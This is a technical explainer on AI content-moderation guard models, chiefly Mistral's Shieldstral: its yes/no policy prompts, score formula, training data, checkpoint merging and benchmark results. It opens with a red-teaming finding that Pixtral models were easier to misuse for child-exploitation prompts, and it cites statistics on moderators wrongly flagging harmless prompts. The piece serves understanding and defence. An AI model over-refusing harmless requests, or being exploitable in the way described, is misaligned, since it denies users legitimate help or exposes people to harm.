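A ratio of 60 doesn't show how often the Pixtral models failed. If it compares failure rates, the other models failed on at most one prompt in 60, or about 1.7%. Even if all 500 prompts had concerned child exploitation, that would be at most eight failures, so a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio considerably. The tests also can't separate a model's built-in safeguards from any filters the hosting company runs around it. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by chance alone, and it suggests that the Pixtral models, as offered for rent, were much easier to misuse.

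Enkrypt AI had a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI safety and compliance products. Its *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025) recommended guardrails for text and images, continuous stress testing and real-time monitoring. This interest is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, though it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

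Mistral told Euronews it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, to test models for such weaknesses. Thorn, with which Mistral had made child-safety commitments in 2024, said it was not currently working with Mistral on such tests, though the two were in discussions.

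A deployer could have used Mistral's moderation service to check the Pixtral models' replies, because those were text, but not to examine the images.

### In a guard model that the deployer runs

Mistral does not host Shieldstral, which can examine images. Mistral AI's tutorial for application developers, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, describes the model as "self-hosted only". Deployers need no Mistral API key, and Mistral doesn't receive the messages they check. The licence allows another company to host Shieldstral and rent out access, and that company would then see the messages. Mistral's download page on Hugging Face listed no provider that hosts it.

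The deployer writes the rule and sets the threshold. Some of the tutorial's examples have no counterpart among the hosted service's eleven categories. One question is whether an assistant has failed to offer crisis resources to a person in distress, so a high score would mean the reply left them out. Another, for a children's educational platform, is whether a request could lead to language or themes unsuitable for children under ten. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scored 0.531, so a platform would flag it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

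The deployer doesn't fully control how Shieldstral applies its rule. The pharmacy can ask whether a reply "encourages" an overdose, but Mistral's training shaped what the model treats as encouragement. If the model counts too much or too little as encouragement, the pharmacy can reword the question, move the threshold or retrain the model. A customer of the hosted service can only move the threshold or turn the category off.

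If Shieldstral were on Mistral's API, Mistral could change it without notice because it is labeled "Public Preview". With its own copy, the pharmacy can keep relying on a threshold it has tested, as long as its messages stay similar. But it must find, test and install better versions itself.

Running Shieldstral gives the pharmacy control of the filter, but not necessarily of the main model. If the pharmacy rents the main model from another company, that company still receives every message that passes the first check, and its built-in safeguards and usage rules still apply. If the pharmacy also runs an open-weight main model, all the safeguards are on its own servers, and it can change or remove any of them.

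## How Shieldstral turns a written policy into a score

A customer of Mistral's hosted moderation service can turn the health category off but cannot rewrite it, because the underlying model, like most guard models, learned its categories in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under some policy, and the model learns to tell the two groups apart. The model is not given the policy itself and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Changing a rule therefore requires new examples and another round of training.

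Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral*, finds two problems with a fixed taxonomy. One is that public datasets define the categories differently. For example, *Llama Guard* (2023), a paper on Meta's guard model, describes an OpenAI moderation service with eleven categories. Three covered self-harm, and one of those was for suicide instructions. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on its own guard model, puts the same instructions under "dangerous content", together with building explosives and promoting terrorism. A company that wants to train one model on both sets of labels has to map one list onto the other, which loses some distinctions.

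The other problem is that whether content is harmful depends on context, as in Mistral's example of the cybersecurity tool and the mental-health platform. Advice on hiding files from whoever monitors a computer is ordinary on the first, but on the second it might help someone in crisis conceal a plan from their family.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, measured this second problem with images. They paired each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of rules. One set might allow nudity in medical teaching, while another, meant for families, forbids it everywhere. For 262 images, the correct verdict was "block" under some sets and "pass" under others. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for handling these reversals correctly.

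Supplying the rules doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 61.0% in the same test but only 2.4 on the measure of reversals. About half the cases called for blocking, so blocking every image without reading the rules would have produced an F1 of about 67%. Song and colleagues did not test Shieldstral.

### The three fields of a request

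A deployer sends its rules to Shieldstral with every request. Each request opens with the same system message, which instructs the model to judge whether a document meets the requirements and specifies that "the answer can only be 'yes' or 'no'". Three labelled fields follow, which the table shows filled in for the online pharmacy from the earlier example.

| Field | What it contains | The pharmacy's text |
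|---|---|---|
| Instruct | The context, how strict to be and, optionally, what counts as unsafe | "You are reviewing messages sent to an online pharmacy. Apply a strict standard." |
| Query | One yes/no question | "Does this message suggest that the writer may intend self-harm?" |
| Document | The content to judge | "How many of these sleeping tablets can I take at once?" |

"Query" and "document" are odd words for content moderation because they come from search engines. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) describes a reranker, a model that sorts search results by how well each document matches a query. Like Shieldstral, it receives an instruction, a query and a document, and compares the likelihood of "yes" with that of "no". *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) covers a later version that accepts images. The system message in that paper is nearly identical to Shieldstral's,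 so Mistral probably adapted it. Shieldstral's score likewise measures how well the content fits the question.

Mistral advises deployers to keep the Instruct field the same across a product and to write the rule in the Query field as a full question rather than a keyword such as "self-harm". The Instruct field can ask for a strict, moderate or lenient standard, and Mistral varied this wording in training so that it would affect the verdict.

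The pharmacy therefore has two ways to be stricter. It can change the policy's wording, which changes the score, or lower the threshold, which flags more messages without changing their scores. If it does both on the same day, it won't know which change caused the extra alerts.

### From two words to one number

Shieldstral runs the request through its layers once, in a single forward pass, which produces a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot would pick one token, add it to the text and run again, perhaps hundreds of times for a long answer. Shieldstral stops after one pass, and the deployer's software looks up the probabilities of just two tokens, "yes" and "no".

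The software reads their log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. If z_yes and z_no stand for these two numbers, the safety score s is:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is -0.22 and z_no is -1.61. The exponential function turns them back into probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20, so:

s = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80

The division changes the score when some of the probability goes to other tokens. If "yes" had a probability of 0.40, "no" had 0.10 and other tokens had the remaining 0.50, the score would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80.

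Only the difference between the two log-probabilities affects the result, as a rearranged version of the formula shows:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(-(z_yes - z_no)))

A difference of zero gives a score of 0.5, which is Mistral's test threshold, so the software flags content whenever "yes" is more likely than "no". In the example the difference is 1.39, which makes "yes" four times as likely as "no". The pharmacy's earlier score of 0.38 means that "no" was about 1.6 times as likely as "yes". A score of 0.80 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such messages are violations. A deployer can check this only by scoring messages whose correct labels it already knows.

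Mistral's sample code for the vLLM server software requests the twenty most likely tokens and searches them for "yes" and "no". If it finds neither, it assigns both a log-probability of -10, which makes the score exactly 0.5. The message then passes at the default threshold, because the code flags only scores above it. Finding neither word should be rare, since Mistral trained the model to answer with one of the two, but a badly assembled request could cause it. Repeated scores of exactly 0.5 are a reason to check the software.

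### One message under two policies

Suppose someone writes, "Just coffee and apples since Monday, and I feel amazing!" The message contains no threat, insult or request for help. The table shows how two websites might judge it. The scores are illustrative and do not come from a test of the model.

| Website | Instruct | Query | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | "You are reviewing comments on a recipe site. Apply a lenient standard." | "Does this message advertise a weight-loss product?" | 0.03 | Published |
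| Recovery forum for people with eating disorders | "You are reviewing posts on an eating-disorder recovery forum. Apply a strict standard." | "Does this message praise or encourage going without food?" | 0.88 | Held for a moderator |

Both sites use the same model and the same weights. Only the text in two of the fields differs.

With a fixed taxonomy, the forum would have to use the closest category, probably self-harm. If the message scored 0.15 there, the forum could catch it by lowering its threshold to 0.1, but it would also flag many members who write about their illness to support one another.

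### What a yes/no question can cover

The same format works for judging users' messages, a model's replies and images, and for detecting refusals. To judge a reply in context, the deployer puts the user's message and the reply in the Document field and labels each part. Mistral trained the model on many labelling styles, so any consistent style should work. When the question is whether the assistant refused, a high score indicates a refusal rather than a violation.

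An image also goes in the Document field, alone or with text such as a caption. The question can concern the image, the caption or both. For questions about both, the technical report describes a training rule that counted the content as unsafe if either part was unsafe. Under that rule, a photograph of a house with the caption "She's alone until six" is safe because each part is harmless on its own, although together they could be a threat. Deployers worried about such combinations should test them.

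Fitting a real policy into one question is harder. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another guard model that applies deployers' policies, describes the rules that large platforms write for human moderators. These rules are exacting and grow longer as their writers try to cover more exceptions. Shieldstral answers one question per request, so a platform must first break such a document into questions. If it has ten rules, the platform must send ten requests for every message.

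Mistral offers a shortcut in which the deployer lists the categories in the Instruct field and asks a single broad question, such as "Is this content unsafe?" This produces one score, which doesn't show which rule the content broke. A platform could ask the broad question first, then ask the ten specific questions only about messages the model flags. If the model flagged 50 of 1,000 messages, the platform would send 1,500 requests instead of 10,000, but it would never ask the specific questions about violations that the broad question missed.

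One small test suggests that the broad question works reasonably well for a first check whose mistakes a second check can correct. The test used 200 items from an OpenAI moderation dataset, half of them unsafe, and the LiteRT community's version of Mistral's model, converted to run on phones and other devices. With a broad question, the model caught about 96% of the unsafe items, and about 22% of the items it flagged were harmless.

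#### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a question may change the score, even if a person would see no difference in meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small general-purpose models as moderators and reworded their instructions. On XSTest, a set of prompts for finding exaggerated caution, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless prompts under the original wording and 49% under the paraphrase. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 21% to 24%. Sensitivity to wording appears to vary widely between models, so a deployer cannot assume that Shieldstral resembles either one.

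Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated harmless rewording from real changes of policy. They asked four general-purpose models to judge records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators confirmed that the rewritten policies kept their meaning, and the researchers repeated identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Rewording alone changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than chance did. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions into their own section at the start was the most disruptive change.

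Changing the policy's meaning had a much larger effect than rewording it. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The verdicts therefore depended on the policy's meaning as well as its phrasing. If Shieldstral behaves similarly, a deployer who changes "strict" to "lenient" in the Instruct field should expect a different set of flagged messages and retest the threshold.

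Shieldstral may be less sensitive to wording than these models because Mistral trained it on many phrasings of the same questions. Mistral's published results don't show whether it is, because the adaptability test used one fixed wording for each category. That made the test repeatable, but it didn't measure how much a paraphrase would change the score. A deployer can measure this by writing each question in several ways and comparing the scores on its own messages.

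#### Unexplained and reversed scores

Shieldstral doesn't explain its scores. If a harmless message scores 0.80, the deployer can't tell whether the model misinterpreted the message, applied the question too broadly or reacted to a single word. The deployer can ask narrower questions and see which score high, but still has to infer the cause from the results. A user who appeals against a decision may also want an explanation, which the score doesn't provide.

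A deployer can also misread the score. If the question is "Is this image safe from violence?", a high score means the image is safe, as in the earlier example of images for minors. About 30% of the roughly 2,000 question phrasings that Mistral generated for image training were of this kind, so the model should be able to answer them. But the sample code prints "UNSAFE" for any score above the threshold, whatever the question, so it would label an image that scored 0.90 on being safe from violence as unsafe.

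Subtracting the score from 1 corrects the direction, giving 0.10 in this case. But that figure may differ from the score for the opposite question, "Does this image contain violence?", because the scores for "yes" and "no" add up to 1 only within a single request, and the two questions are separate requests. It is simpler to word every moderation question so that "yes" means a violation.

### Other guard models that accept a policy

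Other guard models accept a policy at the time of use, but they differ in how they reach a verdict.

| Guard model | Policy it receives | Reasoning before the verdict | Output | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | One question, with optional context | None | Score | Text and images |
| ShieldGemma (2, 9 or 27 billion) | One written principle | None | Score | Text |
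| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 or 120 billion) | One or more full policies | Always, at one of three levels of effort | Reasoning and a label | Text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4 billion) | Its own taxonomy or the deployer's policy | Optional | Labels, with reasoning if requested | Text and one image |

ShieldGemma is the closest to Shieldstral. Its prompt contains a written principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the content violates it. Google's formula for the score has two extra settings, T and α:

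s = (exp(z_yes / T) + α) / (exp(z_yes / T) + exp(z_no / T) + 2α)

Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which makes this formula the same as Shieldstral's. Raising either setting moves the score towards 0.5 but never across it. In the example that gave 0.80, setting T to 2 gives about 0.67, while keeping T at 1 and setting α to 0.1 gives about 0.75.

Sources disagree about whether ShieldGemma is policy-adaptive. Mistral says it is, because a deployer can replace the principle in the prompt. Chakrabarti and colleagues list it among the models with pre-defined policies, and Google did train it on six types of harm. But Google replaced its own definitions with OpenAI's when it tested the model on an OpenAI dataset. The prompt can therefore be adapted, but how well the model follows a rule unlike those six needs testing. The two sources also disagree about Llama Guard 4, which Mistral marks as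 not adaptive and Chakrabarti and colleagues describe as promptable with few or no examples.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard takes a whole policy, such as a gaming forum's rules on discussing cheats, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can also apply several policies at once, though not reliably. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the smaller model got every policy right for only 43.6% of the items in an internal test. Mistral advises asking about one policy at a time, which avoids this problem but requires more requests.

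A moderator can read the reasoning of OpenAI's model to see how it interpreted a rule, which isn't possible with Shieldstral. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

In its standard mode, Nemotron labels content as safe or unsafe and can name the categories involved. When given a deployer's own policy, it can reason before it labels the content. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol. The question would be unsafe under the model's default policy, but the custom policy allows general advice on health and diet. The model cites that permission in its reasoning and concludes that the question is safe. Most of the rest of the reasoning is about how to format the answer.

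Reasoning doesn't always improve the verdict. In Nvidia's tests, it raised Nemotron's score from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for game development but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film production. Song and colleagues found a clearer benefit when the rules for an image changed. With reasoning turned on, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B rose from 4.4 to 17.8 on their measure of reversals, but the time per image rose from 89 milliseconds to about 20 seconds, too long a delay for most chat services to add to every message.

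OpenAI combines the two approaches in its own products. For subjects such as self-harm, small, fast guard models first pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then examines it. OpenAI says safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. A deployer could build a similar system from open weights, with Shieldstral scoring every message and GPT-OSS-Safeguard examining those that score near the threshold.

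## How Shieldstral was trained to tell similar policies apart

A guard model can recognise harmful content well but be poor at deciding which rule it breaks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) tested whether guard models could identify unsafe conversations from public datasets and assign them to one of 15 categories. Qwen3Guard-8B, which has its own fixed taxonomy, reached an F1 of 80.2% on the first task but averaged only 26.6% across the categories. Part of the gap arose because its taxonomy differs from the 15 categories. Retraining the model on those categories raised its average to 70.5%, but the average was 19.2% on two datasets left out of the retraining.

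Fixed-taxonomy models do worse still when deployers write the rules. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a test of 543 dialogues with rules that go well beyond the usual harms. One rule, for example, limits each reply to three sentences. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard-8B on the same test, and it caught 2.25% of the 267 violations, which works out to six, with no false alarms.

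Song and colleagues' test showed the same weakness with images, and the way developers train such models helps explain it. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) judged one set of images under five policies. The most lenient policy allowed every image, and the strictest banned 59%. Models trained under a single policy did well on that policy and much worse on the others.

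Mistral trained Shieldstral on questions as well as content, and chose the questions so that the content alone wouldn't determine the answer.

### From clashing labels to yes/no questions

Mistral trained the model on about 54.1 million samples. Each consists of a piece of content, a yes-or-no question about it and the correct answer, in the same three-field format that deployers use.

| Source | Samples | Share | Main purpose |
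|---|---|---|---|
| Public text datasets | 45.2 million | 84% | Broad coverage of harms, attacks and refusals |
| Text generated by a language model | 4.4 million | 8% | Fine distinctions between similar rules |
| Image-based data | 4.5 million | 8% | Linking the same rules to pictures |

The public datasets label messages in incompatible ways. One might mark a message only as toxic or not toxic, while another has separate labels for insults, threats and hate speech. *Shieldstral* describes how Mistral wrote a separate program for each dataset to convert its labels into questions. For the message "Nobody here likes you, get lost", the first dataset's label becomes "Is this message toxic?" and the second's becomes "Does this message insult someone?" The answer to both is "yes", and Mistral doesn't have to decide whether "toxic" and "insult" mean the same thing.

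Mistral also set a standard for each dataset and wrote it into the instructions. The standard was strict for jailbreak attempts and unsafe images, where harm can be subtle, and moderate for general safety data, hate speech and toxicity. It was lenient for data on reply quality and everyday dialogue, so that the model would flag only clear harm. A language model wrote many versions of each instruction, and each sample uses one at random.

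The standard therefore varies by dataset, and Mistral describes no samples in which the same message gets a "yes" under a strict instruction and a "no" under a lenient one. The model may have partly learned to associate "strict" with jailbreak attempts and "lenient" with ordinary chat, which is less useful than learning to judge the same message by two standards. A deployer can check this by scoring the same borderline messages under both instructions.

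### One text with two answers

Mistral made several training samples from each labelled text by changing the question. Suppose an insult in a public dataset is labelled as hate speech against elderly people. The correct answer is "yes" to "Is this message unsafe?", "Does this message contain hate speech?" and "Does this message contain hate speech against elderly people?" The answer is "no" to the same question about immigrants and to a question about fraud. Mistral also paired harmless texts with general questions about harm, to which the answer is "no".

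Any given text breaks few of the rules, so this method produces far more "no" samples than "yes" samples. To balance them, Mistral could repeat each "yes" sample with a reworded instruction and question. The 45.2 million samples therefore contain a smaller number of distinct texts, which Mistral doesn't report.

Public labels are often too coarse to teach fine distinctions, so Mistral used a large language model to write new examples. The language model received a harmless text, a target category and a sibling, meaning a category next to the target in Mistral's taxonomy. It rewrote the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and wrote a question about each category. In the invented example below, the target is plagiarism and the sibling is piracy.

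| Part | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless original | "I finished my history essay last night and I'm rather proud of it." | |
| Rewritten text | "I copied my cousin's history essay last night and put my own name on it." | |
| Question about the target | "Does this text describe presenting someone else's work as one's own?" | Yes |
| Question about the sibling | "Does this text describe sharing films or music without permission?" | No |

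The two training samples contain the same rewritten text, so a model that ignores the question has to give the same answer to both. Training penalises this. For each sample, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer (the cross-entropy loss). If the model gives "yes" a probability of p both times, and "no" the rest, the penalty for the pair is:

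-ln(p) - ln(1 - p)

This has a minimum of 1.39 at p = 0.5, where the model is guessing. A model that reads the question might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for plagiarism and 0.1 for piracy, which reduces the penalty to 2 × 0.105, or 0.21. Detecting only that the writer did something wrong doesn't lower the penalty, because that applies equally to both questions.

The prompt Mistral published for this rewriting specified that the new text be in the language of the original, but that both questions be in English. The generated data therefore taught the model to apply English questions to text in other languages. A French deployer should compare English and French versions of its questions before choosing one.

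Deployers often need to distinguish two versions of the same rule, as well as separate rules such as those on plagiarism and piracy. For example, a school might ban copied passages outright, while a newspaper allows them in quotation marks. Feng and colleagues trained their guard model on such differences by keeping a record of an AI agent's actions unchanged and altering the policy's permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions, which could change the correct verdict. Mistral used a prompt to generate questions about two categories, but the prompt had no instructions about exceptions, so it is less clear how well Shieldstral learned to apply them.

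### The 73 training categories

To identify sibling categories, Mistral combined 11 taxonomies from existing datasets into one with 11 broad classes, such as violence, privacy and intellectual property, and 73 narrow categories at the lowest level. It used the categories only to produce varied pairs of examples, hoping that the model would learn to tell similar categories apart and could do the same with policies outside the taxonomy.

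The classes differ in their number of categories because the source datasets were uneven. The class for hate, discrimination and harassment has 15 categories in five groups, and the one for crime has 13. Privacy has two, "Privacy Violation" and "Personal Information Related", which even a person might struggle to tell apart. The model was trained on a much wider range of distinctions between kinds of abuse than between kinds of privacy breach, so deployers have more reason to test rules about personal data closely.

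Mistral also used the levels of the taxonomy to get more samples from each rewrite. A text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, so Mistral added a "yes" sample for each level. A text about plagiarism could yield three "yes" samples, for plagiarism, the group it belongs to and intellectual property, but only one "no", for piracy. Unless Mistral corrected this ratio, the generated data would have pushed the model towards answering "yes".

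### Filtering out wrong labels

Many public datasets contain wrong labels. *Protect* (2025), a paper on guard models for companies, reports that manual checks found many labels that reflected keywords rather than the meaning of the whole text. A comment about a "killer workout", for example, might be labeled violent. A model trained on these labels would learn to react to individual words.

Mistral used an open-source language model to label the samples again, both for whether the content was unsafe and for its category. It removed samples where the model's label differed from the dataset's.

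This method removes mistakes, but it can also remove difficult cases that the dataset had labelled correctly. Mo and colleagues had three language models label 32,460 samples in the same two ways. All three agreed on 20,133, and people decided the remaining 12,327, or 38%. Disagreement between a language model and a label is thus a weak sign of error, particularly for content near the boundary of a rule. Mistral instead discarded samples where the model and the label disagreed, and it doesn't report how many it removed or whether people checked any.

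The filter also brought another company's or community's idea of harm into the training data, because it kept only samples that matched the language model's judgments. Mistral acknowledges in the model card that both the public and the generated data still contain some bias and noise.

### Making do with few unsafe images

Public datasets of unsafe images are smaller than those of text and cover fewer kinds of harm, and Mistral could not use a language model to generate new images. It added images from general-purpose datasets built for training models to recognise objects. Nearly all of these images are harmless, so they provided plenty of "no" samples.

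Since changing images at scale is difficult, Mistral varied the questions. A language model wrote them from a list of 14 kinds of visual harm across sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. It also wrote near misses, which ask about a different harm from the same area as the one shown in the image. For a photograph of someone spraying graffiti, a near miss might ask about burglary.

A second model then scored how well each question fitted its image, and Mistral removed pairs that looked mislabelled. It filtered the harmless images more strictly than the violations because violations were scarcer. The near misses went through the same filter.

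For their test, Piao and colleagues changed the image instead. They used an image-editing model to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones that differed only in the offending detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, a model has to detect that detail to tell the two pictures apart. Mistral's near misses teach Shieldstral to read the question closely, but they give it less practice at detecting small details that make an image unsafe.

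Mistral published no results showing how much any of these steps helped with images. All of its published comparisons between training stages use text.

### The base model and the added weights

Mistral built Shieldstral by further training Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512, a small general-purpose model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's paper on that model family, the company made this model by shrinking Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then 8 billion, and finally 3 billion. At each size, it removed the layers and internal dimensions that seemed to matter least, then trained the smaller model to reproduce the predictions of Mistral Small 3.1. It copied the part that processes images, which has 410 million parameters, from Mistral Small 3.1 without changes.

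The base model can continue a text, but Mistral had not yet trained it to follow instructions. Another version, Ministral 3B Instruct, did get that training.

To turn the base model into a guard model, Mistral used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of added ones. A layer of the model contains large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then uses:

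W + B × A

The Ministral model has a width of 3,072, and training a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix directly means adjusting about 9.4 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts about 98,000, or roughly 1% as many. (Mistral doesn't report the size it chose, so 16 is only an example.) After training, B × A can be added to W, so the finished model is no larger than before.

Mistral also tried adjusting all the weights and found little difference from LoRA. On its validation set of fine-grained rules, LoRA had an F1 of 84.4% and full training had 83.9%. On Aegis v2, a public dataset of prompts and replies, full training was slightly ahead, with 87.8% against 87.1%. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who want to retrain Shieldstral on a company's own rules, since LoRA needs much less memory.

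### Merging three checkpoints

Mistral trained two versions of the guard model, one on public data alone and the other on both public and generated data. Mistral then merged the two versions with Ministral 3B Instruct into a single set of weights.

| Checkpoint | Weight in the merge | What Mistral wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public and generated data | 0.6 | Telling similar rules apart |
| Public data only | 0.3 | Reliable scores on ordinary safety tests |
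| Ministral 3B Instruct | 0.1 | Following instructions |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The simplest way to merge several is to take a weighted average of each number. Mistral used a variant called spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which treats the weights as arrows and moves along an arc from one to the other rather than along a straight line. If θ is the angle between arrows a and b, and t is the distance to travel from a towards b, from 0 to 1, the result is:

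(sin((1 - t)θ) / sin θ) × a + (sin(tθ) / sin θ) × b

SLERP follows the arc between two arrows because plain averaging shortens the result. If two arrows of equal length are 60 degrees apart, their plain average is 13% shorter than either, while SLERP keeps the full length. Checkpoints that descend from the same base model are usually separated by a much smaller angle, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

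SLERP combines only two checkpoints at a time, so Mistral had to merge in steps. For instance, it could have moved a third of the way from the combined-data checkpoint to the public-data one, then a tenth of the way from the result to Instruct, which gives proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Mistral doesn't state the order, which can slightly affect the outcome.

Merging the three checkpoints requires no further training and produces one model of the original size to deploy. Running them separately and averaging their scores would take about three times as much compute.

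### What each step added

Mistral measured each stage on a validation set built with the same contrastive method as the generated training data. Validation sets are used to compare versions during development, and Mistral kept this one separate from the final test. The table gives the results, with F1 on Aegis v2 for comparison. The two columns of counts are estimates calculated from Mistral's percentages.

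| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations caught (of 622) | Other items flagged (of 378) | F1 on Aegis v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 286 | 29 | 88.5% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 591 | 188 | 87.1% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 533 | 46 | 88.0% |

The base model never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 378 of every 1,000 items called for "no" and 622 for "yes". The "no" items were probably not harmless messages, since contrastive pairs are built from texts that break a neighbouring rule. Flagging one means confusing two rules, so these figures can't be used to predict how many innocent customers a pharmacy would flag.

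After training on public data, the model's "yes" answers were usually right, but it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated data nearly eliminated the misses but also made the model flag about half of the items it should have passed. Mistral had designed the generated data to prevent this confusion between neighbouring rules. One possible cause of the excess flags is the surplus of "yes" samples from the upper levels of the taxonomy.

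Merging cut the share of items wrongly flagged from about half to one in eight, but also lowered recall somewhat. Most of the gain came from mixing in the public-data checkpoint. Adding only Instruct to the combined-data checkpoint raised F1 from 84.4% to 84.6%, whereas the full merge reached 88.7%. Adding Instruct to the public-data checkpoint helped more, raising F1 from 61.1% to 65.3%. Mistral did not test the final mixture without Instruct, so Instruct's contribution to it is unknown.

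The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* highlights the 23.3 points of F1 that the generated data added. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the generated data. The set has so many "yes" items that a filter that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%, well above the 61.1% for public data. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, rose less at this step, from 62.7% to 77.6%, and then reached 86.1% with the merge.

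Some of these changes may also reflect a shift in scores rather than better judgement, since changing the threshold for either checkpoint would have traded precision against recall too. Readers could separate the two effects only if Mistral published precision and recall for each checkpoint at many thresholds.

#### The cost on ordinary safety data

On Aegis v2, the generated data lowered F1 by 1.4 points, from 88.5% to 87.1%. Precision fell by 0.9 points and recall by 1.9. *Shieldstral* attributes the risk to distribution drift, in which generated examples differ from ordinary datasets and pull the model away from them. The merge recovered 0.9 of the 1.4 points, entirely through recall, which rose to 86.4%, slightly above its starting point. Precision fell further, to 89.7%.

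The half-point loss is small compared with the gain of more than 27 points on fine-grained rules. But Aegis v2 is the only public dataset for which Mistral reported this comparison, and the loss could be larger on others.

#### Whether the gain carries over

The same language models wrote both the generated training data and the validation set, so Shieldstral may have scored better on validation partly because it had learned their style, in addition to anything it learned about rules. The final test of adaptability is better evidence because it used different language models and separately designed categories, but Mistral didn't use it to evaluate the individual training stages.

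*UniGuard* (2026) found that such gains can be narrow. It added examples with written policies to the training of a small guard model. The model's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same source, but barely improved on two other tests. The data and method differed from Mistral's, so the result doesn't show that Shieldstral's gain is equally narrow. But it is a good reason not to assume that a deployer will see the same 23.3-point gain with its own rules.

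### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral explains its method in detail but doesn't name the public datasets in the training mix or the 11 taxonomies it combined. It also doesn't identify the language models that reworded the instructions, checked the labels and wrote the generated examples, or the model that filtered the images. The model card doesn't list the training data either. This fits Mistral's general policy of keeping datasets and "training logic" private to protect its intellectual property.

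Hoover and colleagues disclosed much more about a comparable model than Mistral did about Shieldstral. They named the four public datasets they used and the language models that wrote and labelled their dialogues, and they released their data. Three people checked 743 of the generated examples, a sample that deliberately included many hard ones. The checkers' agreement with the automatic labels was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mistral reports no such check of its generated training data.

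Some information about the base model is public because EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3B lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, along with conversations from users of Mistral's products who had not opted out. It also lists Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 among the models that produced artificial data. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the summary a C for transparency, partly because it lacked a full list of large public datasets. The summary covers the Base, Instruct and Reasoning versions, but not the 54.1 million samples used to turn the base model into Shieldstral.

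These gaps limit what a deployer can do when modifying the model. The deployer can retrain Shieldstral on its own examples and use Mistral's published prompts to generate new contrastive pairs with a language model of its choice. But if the model keeps misjudging nurses' slang, for example, the deployer can't check whether the training data lacked such messages, whether they were labelled wrongly, or whether the filter removed them. It also can't tell whether the public-data checkpoint did well on Aegis v2 because Mistral had trained it on other parts of that dataset.

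## How accurate Shieldstral is

Mistral tested Shieldstral on 16 public datasets, 13 of text and three of images, and compared it with ten other guard models. Some text datasets contain both users' prompts and models' replies, which Mistral scored separately, so the 13 text datasets produced 18 results. Mistral kept the test items out of the training data, according to the technical report, *Shieldstral*. But because it hasn't named its training datasets, outsiders can't check how closely the training items resemble the test items.

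### Text, images and refusals

Shieldstral's average F1 on text is 84.9%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The first column of the table gives the averages that The Decoder reported from Mistral's charts. The other two columns are calculated from the 15 text results on Mistral's model card, 11 from English datasets and four from multilingual ones.

| Guard model | All text | English | Multilingual |
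|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.9% | 86.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 84.9% | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 84.0% | 85.3% | 80.9% |
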